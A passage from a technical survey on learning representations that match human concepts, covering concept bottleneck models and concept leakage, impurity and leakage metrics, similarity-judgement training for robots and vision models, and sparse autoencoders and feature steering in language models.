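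In one joint model with λ = 0.01, however, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. The bird models were also awkward to correct because their second step takes raw scores with no fixed range. Koh and colleagues had to choose a score to stand for "yes", and used the 95th percentile of each concept's scores in training. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts. The simulation assumed that people never misjudge a visible feature.

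### How a score can carry a second concept

A correction can backfire when a concept's score holds more than the concept. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it is a failure of alignment in the sense of the section on vocabulary. Suppose a model scores birds for "black wings", and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes:

| Wings | Belly | Score for "black wings" | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not black | Not red | 0.01 | No |
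| Not black | Red | 0.03 | No |
| Black | Not red | 0.97 | Yes |
| Black | Red | 0.99 | Yes |

The reading is right for every bird, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the exact score also encodes the colour of the belly. If two species differ only in their bellies, f can distinguish them using a number labelled "black wings", and an explanation of its answer will wrongly point to the wings. Someone who corrects a score to exactly 1 also erases the belly information without knowing it was there.

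Leakage can develop during training without anyone designing it. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee-grading models with a single concept each. The true value of one concept predicts the grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so the single score must have held other information about the knee. Independent models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about what the true concept allows. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that does what people want from a bottleneck.

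Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that information still leaks when the answer is kept out of concept training. They trained a network to recognise the digits 4 and 5 on a set of handwritten digits that contained neither, so the correct label was always "no". A second network then used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. The labels contain no information about that, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores leaked this information because a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and therefore roughly where it lies among the other images. An image's position along the single direction in which the images vary most was enough for 86% accuracy.

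A missing concept makes the problem worse. In another test, three independent yes-or-no concepts determined the answer, which was "yes" when at least two of them held. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a joint model labels for only two, which settle the answer only when they agree. They measured the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. The two true labels alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999, so its concept scores must have carried information about the third concept too.

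Adding a spare code for the missing concept did not reliably help, because the code often failed to capture that concept. Removing correlations between the concepts did not help either, since uncorrelated codes can still depend on each other. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 is only a partial remedy. It would erase the pattern in the bird table, but even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe simple images surprisingly well.

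### Measuring the extra information

Concept accuracy cannot detect any of this. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, proposed the oracle impurity score (OIS), which compares what a score reveals about other concepts with what the true label reveals:

OIS = (2/k) ‖ π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c) ‖

Entry i, j of the table π(ĉ, c) is the AUC of a small neural network that predicts concept j from the model's score for concept i. The table π(c, c) uses the true labels in place of the model's scores, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An impurity score of 0 means no impurity. Concepts that naturally occur together do not count as impure, because the true labels serve as the baseline.

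In the bird example, suppose wings and bellies vary independently and the model's score for "red belly" is clean. The true wing label predicts the belly with an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, while the wing score predicts it with an AUC of 1. The other three entries match, so the OIS is 0.5.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the OIS on artificial scores built much like those in the table, with the exact value of each of five concept scores encoding the other four concepts. The OIS was 4.7% for clean scores and 22.6% for these, while MIG stayed at 99.93% and DCI disentanglement barely moved, from 99.99% to 99.50%. Even so, 22.6% seems to greatly understate how much the scores encoded. The five concepts were mildly correlated, and a network that decoded the scores perfectly would have given an OIS of about 75%. A low OIS may therefore only mean that the network failed to find the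 encoded information.

The score did identify models that got worse when someone corrected their concepts. Two models trained on dSprites had similar accuracy, but one passed on probabilities and the other passed on raw scores. Correcting randomly chosen concepts improved the first model and harmed the second, which was also less pure. A companion measure, the niche impurity score, measures information spread over several codes, but *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that it appeared to fall as leakage rose, when it should have risen.

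*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) points out that neither impurity score measures which parts of the image a model uses to predict a concept. Margeloiu and colleagues had already found that heat maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, although they caution that heat maps may be unreliable for these models.

Newer work often measures leakage directly as information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses concept-task leakage, which for concept i is

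max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) )

Leakage is the share of the information in the answer that a concept's score provides beyond what the true concept would. If the answer in the bird example depends only on the belly, the wing score has a leakage of 1. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found an average leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a whole vector and so has more room for other information. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but it avoids leakage by predicting the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

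### Adding disentanglement

If leakage means that codes mix several things, disentanglement seems likely to reduce it. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) applies this idea by training a variational autoencoder with concept labels. Some of its codes stand for labelled concepts, and a linear classifier predicts the answer from those alone. The remaining codes are used only to rebuild the image, so they can hold details that have no label.

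GlanceNets and concept bottleneck models were similarly accurate on dSprites, MPI3D and photographs of celebrities, with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. GlanceNets had better alignment, as measured by DCI with linear predictors, in 13 of 15 comparisons. Their lead in alignment reached about 15 percentage points on dSprites and was almost 8 on the celebrity photographs when all training images had concept labels.

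Disentanglement did not stop leakage in either of two tests by Marconato and colleagues, who measured leakage as twice the distance between a model's accuracy and 50%. In a variant of the digit test, the models learned the concepts "4" and "5" from images of those digits, then had to sort the other eight digits into odd and even. Leakage was about 28% for the bottleneck model and about 2% for the GlanceNet. But GlanceNets include a step that rejects unfamiliar images. This step rejected about 85% of the test images, and the researchers gave these a random answer. Without it, the GlanceNet's leakage was about 30%. In a similar test on dSprites, the GlanceNet's leakage without the step was 98%, compared with 80% for the bottleneck model. Rejection is a sensible precaution against unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't remove leaked information from the codes, so it helps little with leakage on the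 familiar images that a model accepts.

GlanceNets also assume that each labelled concept is itself a generative factor. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *CoLiDR*, object that a concept like "black hair" may depend on several factors, and that one of those factors, "black", may also contribute to "black beard". Their model first learns unlabelled codes with a β-VAE. It passes each code through its own small network, then forms each concept from a different weighted sum of the outputs. A second set of networks learns to recover the original codes from the concepts.

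This is closer to how the colour patches work. With one code per colour channel, CoLiDR could build a yes-or-no concept "pale" by requiring all three channels to be high. It could not build "grey", because grey depends on whether the channels are equal, and a sum of separate effects cannot represent that.

Sinha and colleagues' model, CoLiDR, was mostly about as accurate as existing models. It scored 82.8% on the celebrity data set, the same as the bottleneck model, and 52.1% on photographs of animals, compared with 53.1% for the bottleneck model. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless count three wins out of four data sets. On the celebrity data set, heat maps for CoLiDR's two most important codes overlapped the reference regions by 63% on average, compared with 24% for the bottleneck model. This suggests that CoLiDR relies on more relevant parts of the image, but the researchers did not test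 for leakage.

Kazhdan and colleagues compared bottleneck models with variational autoencoders trained on pairs of images. Bottleneck models made better use of concept labels overall. On cut-down versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes, both kinds of model needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before average concept accuracy passed 60%. That is far more than the 100 labels that were enough to select a disentangled model in the previous section, but this test was harder because the models had to predict the exact value of every concept.

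Because the autoencoders have to reconstruct the image, they also favour "loud" concepts, Kazhdan and colleagues' term for those that change many pixels. When the possible positions of a shape were far apart, the autoencoders learned its other properties less well, while the bottleneck models were barely affected. A small bone spur changes few pixels, but it may be what the doctor most needs to know about.

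### Who supplied the labels

Concept labels determine which distinctions a model has to make and what they are called, but they also reflect the habits of whoever did the labelling. For the knee X-rays, two radiologists assessed the overall grade and a third settled some of the disagreements, but most of the individual concepts had only one reader. Patients who never showed signs of osteoarthritis had no assessment for most concepts, so the researchers filled in "absent". They also dropped eight of the 18 available concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays.

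Each bird label came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. Some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird in it the same labels, even where males and females look different. As a result, a model can predict "wing pattern" by recognising the species from its head, which may partly explain why the heat maps covered the whole bird.

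Labelling is also expensive, but less so when an expert has to look at the image anyway. Koh and colleagues suggest that asking a doctor for a few extra notes may cost less than recruiting another patient.

### Labels from vision-language models

A cheaper option is to label the images with a vision-language model. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to do this: measuring how similar an image is to a written description of the concept, using an object detector to find the concept in the image, or asking a chatbot that accepts images whether the concept is present.

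In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested one model of each kind against the data sets' labels. Precision falls when a model reports concepts that the labels lack, and recall falls when it misses concepts they contain. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Model and method | 3D Shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
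|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, similarity | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO, detection | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA, questions | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

Agreement ranged from excellent to very poor and was worst on the simplest images. Debole and colleagues suspect that computer-drawn shapes differ too much from the photographs these models learned from. The vocabulary may also be part of the problem. The 42 concepts for 3D Shapes would fit ten hues for each of three surfaces, eight sizes and four shapes, and a person would also struggle to say which of eight sizes an object has. On the birds, where Grounding DINO did well, the "expert" labels derive from the crowdworkers' labels.

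Models trained with poor concept labels could still give good final answers. On the faces, the task was to predict the celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other concepts, and every model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of at least 0.95. Yet the average AUC for the concepts was 0.75 with human labels and only 0.32 to 0.51 with machine labels, a gap that checking only the final answers would not reveal. Some of these AUC values would be worse than guessing on the usual scale, so they are safer to use as a ranking than as absolute figures.

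To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues added concepts one at a time, starting with those least related to the answer, and checked how much better the model's scores predicted the answer than the true labels did. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on the faces was 0.92 for the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels, 0.99 for the one trained on LLaVA's, and 0.41 even for the one trained on human labels. On the birds, the model trained on human labels leaked the most, at 0.10, compared with 0.02 or less for the others.

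The three labelling models are old, and newer ones would probably agree with people more often. Better labels would not remove leakage, which also occurs with human labels. They also would not ensure that the model learns the user's concepts. A vision-language model applies a phrase like "bone spur" based on how it appears in its training data, which may differ from how a particular hospital uses it. Developers often have a language model write the list of concepts too, so the eventual user chooses neither the words nor their meaning, and some of the suggested concepts are irrelevant or impossible to see in an image.

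Debole and colleagues suggest a compromise: let the machine label most images and ask people about the concepts it handles badly. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) likewise refines machine-guided models with a minimal number of human annotations. If the people who will use the model provide those annotations, they can also show where the model applies a word differently than they do.

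## Proxy tasks and human similarity judgements

Concept labels work only if somebody can list the concepts. A person who wants a robot to carry coffee may care how close the mug passes to a laptop but never have put this into words. Designers often skip the list and train the model on a proxy task. They may not need the task's answers, but they choose it because solving it should require useful features.

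*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes several proxy tasks from robotics. A network might predict how a robot arm will move after a command, work out which command led from one camera image to the next, or match altered copies of the same image. The designer then keeps the intermediate codes the network computed.

Bobu and colleagues object that such methods are designed to avoid asking people, so the codes they learn need not correspond to anything people care about. Human guidance enters only through the designer's guess about which task will require the right features. They write that "we now trade hand-crafting features for hand-crafting proxy tasks". For example, predicting an arm's movement requires information about its joints but not about a laptop it never touches. The codes could therefore omit the distance to the laptop, even if the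 user cares about that most.

They also write that unsupervised factors match human concepts mainly because of spurious correlation. That seems too strong, since the noise in a variational autoencoder gives it a real bias toward certain axes. They need only the weaker point that nothing in the method checks the axes against a person's concepts.

### What matching altered copies recovers

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what a model can learn by matching altered copies. The designer crops an image or distorts its colours, and the encoder learns to give both versions the same codes. An encoder that gave every image the same codes would succeed trivially, so training must also spread the codes out. The quantity to minimise is

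E ‖ g(x) − g(x̃) ‖² − H( g(x) )

where x is the original, x̃ is the altered copy and g is the encoder. H is the entropy, which is highest when the codes fill their allowed range evenly. Contrastive learning, a common method of this kind, approximates the entropy term by pushing the codes of different images apart.

The theorem divides the factors into content c, which the alterations never change, and style s, which they may. The two images are f(c, s) and f(c, s̃). With unlimited data and perfect training, the codes equal h(c) for some invertible function h, so they hold all the information about the content and depend on nothing else. Codes that also depended on style would differ between the two images, and codes that dropped some of the content would have lower entropy.

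The theorem requires f to be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. Nearly every combination of factor values must be possible, every style factor must have some chance of changing, and the number of codes must equal the number of content factors. The factors may depend on each other, and content may even cause style.

Because h can be any invertible function, the codes can mix the content factors freely. Training on pairs known to share some factors can separate those factors if different pairs share different ones, but here every pair shares the same content factors. If shape and size are both content factors, for example, the task can't separate them.

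In a test on artificial data with five content and five style factors, the codes explained at least 98% of the variance in content. They also explained 80% of the variance in style when style depended on content, as expected, since content then helps to predict style. However, they still explained 37% of the variance in style when the style factors were correlated only with each other, so the separation was imperfect in practice.

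von Kügelgen and colleagues then used computer-drawn images of seven kinds of object, lit by a coloured spotlight. The table shows how well the codes predicted some of the factors, where 1 is perfect. For the kind of object, guessing would score about 0.14.

| Alterations | Kind of object | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
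| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Distorting the colours removed the hues, and cropping removed the positions. With small crops alone, the encoder kept only the background's hue, presumably because that was enough to match two pieces of the same image. No alteration changes the kind of object, so the theorem implies that the encoder should keep it in every row. The encoder kept it only when the designers combined crops with colour distortion. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that real alterations break the theorem's assumptions, for instance by producing colour combinations absent from the original images.

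The paper describes the kind of object as the only content left in the combined case, but the codes also predicted the spotlight's position almost perfectly. This may be because cropping an image does not change the direction of the light on the object.

By choosing the alterations, the designer therefore decides what counts as content, even without thinking of it as a choice of concepts. Colour distortion may help a model recognise chairs, but it would remove the difference between a red belly and a rufous one, which a birdwatcher needs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care with this choice in medical imaging.

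### Asking people which movements are alike

Users can also decide what counts as similar. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), short for similarity-based implicit representation learning, a person watches three robot movements and picks the two most alike. Two movements can follow different paths and still seem alike because both keep a mug low over the table and far from a laptop. The person does not have to name either feature.

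This is a proxy task for the person instead of the model, since the answers matter only as evidence of the person's concepts. Asking about three movements also means that people don't have to decide how alike two movements must be to count as "similar".

Training uses the triplet loss:

L(A, P, N) = max( 0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α )

A and P are the two movements the person chose, N is the odd one out, and d is the squared distance between two movements' codes. The loss is zero when N is farther from A than P is by at least the margin α. Since the person has no reason to treat either chosen movement as the reference point, training calculates the loss with each of them as A and adds the two results.

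Suppose a model has two codes and α = 1, and it places the chosen movements at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the odd one out at (1, 1). From the movement at (0, 0), the loss is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. From the movement at (1, 0), the loss is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, because that movement is as close to the odd one out as to its partner. Moving it to (0.5, 0) makes its squared distance 0.25 from its partner and 1.25 from the odd one out, so the total loss falls to zero.

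A separate stage learns what a particular user wants. The user sees two movements and picks the better one, and a small network learns to turn the codes into a reward R. The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / ( e^R(A) + e^R(B) )

If the reward is 2 for A and 1 for the other option, for example, the model predicts that the user will choose A 73% of the time. One user may want the mug low in case it slips, while another wants it high to avoid the steam from a meal. Both care about height, so Bobu and colleagues expected the same codes to work for both users, with a different reward for each.

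### Simulated users and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, each of whom judged similarity by four known features. One test used a simple grid world, where the features were the distances to three objects and the angle of the robot's hand. The other used a simulated arm with seven joints, where the features were the hand's height above the table, whether it was upright, its horizontal distance to a laptop and its distance to a person. Each arm movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, which the encoder reduced to six codes.

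The comparison included a variational autoencoder, networks trained on the preferences of one or more simulated users, and an untrained network with random weights. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 similarity answers. They measured how accurately a linear regression could predict the four features from the codes, and how well rewards learned from the codes predicted 20 new sets of preferences.

With enough answers, similarity training did best on both measures in both settings. On the arm, 100 answers were too few to help with preferences, but with 1,000 the method beat all the alternatives. The codes were still not perfectly aligned with the true features.

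The variational autoencoder predicted preferences about as well as the other alternatives in the grid world, but far worse on the arm. Starting similarity training from its codes helped in the grid world and hurt on the arm. Bobu and colleagues suggest that reconstruction is a poor training signal when the input is large and its parts are correlated. An autoencoder has to reproduce every joint's position, including many details that do not affect the four features.

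Networks trained on preferences often did worse than the untrained network, possibly because they had learned features that fitted the training preferences but did not carry over to new ones.

### Ten real users

The study with people used the robot arm and only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Ten people, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity questions, and the researchers trained one shared set of codes on all 1,000 answers. Each person then answered 100 preference questions for an assigned scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should avoid by staying high above the table.

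The resulting codes were twice as predictive of the two features as those of an untrained network, the only alternative tested in this study. Preference predictions also improved, but by much less than in the simulations, and the evidence was weaker (p ≈ 0.02, compared with p < 0.0001 for the features). Codes trained on nine people's answers worked almost as well for the tenth, so a new user might not have to answer any similarity questions.

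Bobu and colleagues described both features to the participants before asking about similarity, and they worry that this almost "engineered" the participants' internal representations. This seriously limits the study, because the method is meant for features that nobody has listed. People who have just heard about the table and the laptop will probably compare movements by those two things. The study shows that similarity answers can recover features the participants have been told about, but it provides little evidence that such answers would reveal other features.

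Some participants also found it hard to weigh the two features, for example when two movements were equally high but only one passed near the laptop. Others judged the same movements differently depending on the viewing angle. The codes worked slightly better for the six people whose scenarios involved both features, which may mean that the codes mixed height with distance.

### Adjusting vision models to human judgements

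Researchers can also use similarity judgements to adjust a model already trained on a large collection of images. For the THINGS data set, 12,340 people gave 4.7 million answers about photographs of 1,854 objects, each time choosing the odd one out of three. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) used these answers to learn a matrix W and a shift b that turn a model's codes x into new codes Wx + b.

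The similarity S between two images is the inner product of their new codes, found by multiplying matching codes and adding up the results. For images i, j and k, the predicted probability that people pair i with j is

e^S(i, j) / ( e^S(i, j) + e^S(i, k) + e^S(j, k) )

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the predicted probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts W and b to raise the predicted probabilities of the pairs that people chose.

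Matching the answers as closely as possible made the codes worse for other purposes. The table gives results for one version of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. The middle column shows how often the model picked the same odd one out as the person, and the right-hand column shows its average accuracy at classifying images after five examples per class.

| Codes | Agreement with people | Accuracy after five examples |
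|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 68% |
| Adjusted to human answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Adjusted, but keeping similar images together | 60% | 70% |

Most of the questions compared unrelated objects, so the answers distinguish broad categories such as animals and food but contain little information about the differences between breeds of dog. Adjusting the codes to these answers alone discarded much of the finer detail. Only 12% of images kept the same nearest neighbour after this adjustment, compared with 76% with an added penalty for separating images that had been close together.

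The adjustment did not consistently help models trained only to classify images. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that it works only if the original codes already contain the concepts people use. When they trained on deliberately wrong answers, the adjustment either changed nothing or made the model worse, so the benefit probably came from the human judgements themselves.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, went further by using the human answers to generate many artificial ones. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature* in November 2025. The method has three steps:

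1. Adjust a large "teacher" model to the THINGS answers, including how uncertain people's choices were.
2. Sort a large collection of photographs into clusters using the teacher's codes, draw two images from one cluster and one from another, and record how similar the teacher rates each pair.
3. Train other vision models to reproduce the teacher's similarities, while keeping them close to their original settings.

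The teacher matched 61.7% of people's choices on test questions. The practical maximum was about 66.7%, because people often disagree with each other. The other models were then tested against new answers from 473 people, at three levels of detail. The right-hand column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Type of comparison | Models before | Models after | One person |
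|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were for broad categories, where the adjusted models matched the majority more often than a typical person did. One model originally placed lizards near plants with similar colours and textures, but after the adjustment it placed them closer to other animals. The models also became less certain about comparisons that people took longer to answer. For broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

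The new codes also helped with other tasks. Accuracy after one example per class improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and accuracy on a set of photographs chosen to fool models rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

However, a model that matches the majority's judgements may not match a particular user's. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that people's representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that their models ignore the context of a judgement. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem of context.

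### Why similarity leaves the axes open

A model can match human similarity judgements perfectly without giving each concept its own code. In the triplet example, rotating all the points by 45 degrees moves (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 1) to (0, 1.41). The distances between points stay the same, so the loss does too. But if the original codes stood for height and distance from the laptop, each rotated code would mix the two. The method for vision models has the same limitation, because rotating the codes does not change their inner products.

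Collecting more similarity judgements would not determine the orientation of the arrangement. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) proves that for points filling a connected region of ordinary space, comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C" determine the arrangement only up to shifting, rotating, reflecting and rescaling. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) proves a similar result for points on a sphere, where rotations and reflections remain possible. Both results assume that the answers fit a single set of distances, which people's answers may not do.

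Similarity judgements still provide information that unlabelled data cannot. In the red–green patches example from the section on the impossibility theorem, raising red from 0.5 to 0.9 and then green from 0.5 to 0.9 gives two steps of length 0.4. Measured on that section's dials, the same steps have lengths of 0.45 and 0.35. If someone judges similarity by distance in red and green, enough of their answers would rule out the dials, but not a simple rotation of red and green.

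A few labels might then be enough to find the axes, because a rotation of six codes has only 15 adjustable numbers, far fewer than an arbitrary smooth transformation. Linear independent component analysis could find the axes without labels only if the person's concepts were independent, and named concepts are often correlated.

The usual measures of success do not show whether individual axes match human concepts. The regression in *SIRL*, R², and the general measure of alignment in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* can all undo a rotation. Codes that are "twice as predictive" of height and distance may therefore include none that a user could read as height. Checking this would require tests in which people try to predict or control individual codes.

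Asking a narrower question can connect similarity to a particular concept. Suppose someone sees pure red, pale red and pale green patches. They would pair the two reds if asked to judge by hue, and the two pale patches if asked to judge by paleness. If asked only which patches are similar, people can choose either basis, and a single set of distances then has to combine the different answers.

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) therefore collects odd-one-out answers about named aspects of an image. In one of its video examples, the overall similarity between frames depends mostly on camera angle and sunshine, but a user can choose to compare the position of a cup's handle instead. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) similarly asked participants to focus on what the people in short videos were doing. Specifying an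 aspect makes the answers easier to interpret, but it cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to ask about.

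## Sparse autoencoders in language models

To predict the next word, a language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a new list of numbers for every token. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, each list has 768 numbers. These numbers were not designed for people to read, and a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is that the model represents far more than 768 concepts, so it stores them as overlapping directions in the space of possible lists.

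A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It rewrites the model's internal activity x as a much longer list of features f, many of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)  x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes active features. A popular variant, the Top-K autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k features with the largest activations for each token. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Top-K autoencoders on Pythia-160M with 4,096 features, 40 active at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to decades of earlier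 work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

Sparsity favors some axes over others, which independence alone could not do for normally distributed factors. Suppose one feature at strength 3 is enough to represent a token's activity. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, representing the same activity takes two features at about 2.1 each, and the penalty rises from 3λ to about 4.2λ.

But a preference for few features can favor features that don't match human concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". If "tree" and "sidewalk" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the penalty for describing both is 2λ with separate directions but about 1.4λ with a single combined direction. The combined word is awkward for describing a tree on its own, so which features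 are favored depends on how often the two occur apart. The search is therefore unsupervised in the same sense as before, and people or another language model name the features afterwards from the texts that activate them.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of true factors to check the features against. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, therefore generated 382,459 sentences from grammar rules and labelled each one for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science. They repeated some sentences more than others to control how often positive sentiment and science occurred together.

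The researchers trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activity of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained a supervised probe for each concept value, such as "past tense". They scored every method with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each value, they chose the best feature on the training sentences, then measured its correlation on 1,007 separate sentences to limit the effect of chance matches.

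The probes did best, generally by a wide margin, until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached about 0.9, when their scores dropped sharply. Autoencoders trained on the generated sentences did about as well as public ones trained on a much larger amount of ordinary text. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who already knows which concepts to look for should use a supervised method.

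The DCI scores suggested why the autoencoders lagged. Most features tracked only one concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread over many features (low completeness). Probes limited to a set number of features generally needed about ten before their accuracy levelled off, and even 50 were not enough for the autoencoders with the ReLU penalty. The disentanglement score may be inflated, because DCI favours long lists of codes. Still, simple probes could recover all four concepts almost perfectly from the features, so little information about them was lost.

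### Training on differences

One of the autoencoders in the study, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of sentences. It encodes the difference between the language model's activations on the two sentences, x′ − x, as a list of changes Δf, then reconstructs x′ − x from that list. Training keeps the average of Σ |Δfᵢ| below a fixed limit. The autoencoder has no ReLU, so a change can be positive or negative, as when a sentence goes from present to past tense or back.

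Whatever the two sentences share should cancel out in the difference between their representations. If they differ only in tense, the difference should need only a tense feature, even when science and positive sentiment nearly always occur together in the data. As with the pairs of images in an earlier section, there is a proof that sparse changes identify the factors if they are varied enough. There is no such proof for ordinary sparse autoencoders.

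Mueller and colleagues, however, paired sentences at random rather than choosing pairs that differed in one concept. When all values are equally common, two random sentences differ in about 2.4 of the four concepts on average, and only about 15% of pairs differ in exactly one. The pairs therefore contained almost no human guidance, and the changes were not very sparse. Even so, the difference-trained autoencoders were among the best of the unsupervised methods, and their MCC stayed steady however strongly the two concepts were correlated. They also used the last layer of each model, while the others used a middle one, so the pairing may not fully explain these results. Pairs chosen by a person might help more, but this experiment did not test them.

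### Steering one feature at a time

A feature that tracks a concept might also be a control for it. To test this, Mueller and colleagues picked the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in training. They let the model continue from the altered activity and used probes on its last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. (An increase of 1 in the log-odds takes a probability from 50% to 73%.) The selectivity of a feature is

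|change in its own value| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|

If steering "science" raises its log-odds by 2 and shifts each of the seven voice, tense and sentiment values by 0.5, the selectivity is 2/3.5, or 0.57. A score below 1 means that the side effects add up to more than the intended effect, though the intended concept may still have moved most, as it does here. Independence instead compares how far a value responds to its own feature with how far it responds to the features for other concepts. The table gives the averages, along with the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the autoencoder's training data.

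| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Difference-trained | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Difference-trained | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

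Steering usually raised the intended concept, but it also changed many unrelated ones. A few features did much better than average, with a best selectivity of 1.29 and a best independence of 1.67, both from difference-trained autoencoders. Stronger correlations in training did not consistently worsen the side effects, so these don't seem to come mainly from science and positive sentiment occurring together.

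These side effects also don't come from features interfering with each other. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). For example, if steering one feature raises positive sentiment by 1 and steering a science feature raises it by 0.5, steering both raises it by 1.5. The combined effect is predictable, but steering the science feature still changes the sentiment.

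The high scores did not predict this because they measure when a feature is active, whereas steering depends on how adding the feature's direction affects the rest of the model. Suppose the model's activity consists of two numbers. The model uses the first to represent science, and 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second to represent positive sentiment. A neutral scientific sentence might have the activity (1, −0.75), which gives a sentiment of 0. A feature that copies the first number tracks science perfectly and looks unrelated to sentiment. But raising only the first number by 1 raises sentiment by 0.6, because the second number doesn't change to offset it as it would in a real sentence. The size control in the section on labels and pairs, which also changed an object's colour, had the same fault.

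Arad and colleagues had found that the features that detect a concept in the input are nearly all different from those that control it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with features chosen for their effect on the final probes. These features had larger effects but slightly lower selectivity. Setting features to five times their normal maximum may have exaggerated the side effects. The experiment also covers only four simple concepts in two small models, so it is better evidence that good scores can mislead than of how often they do.

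### Features that depend on the seed

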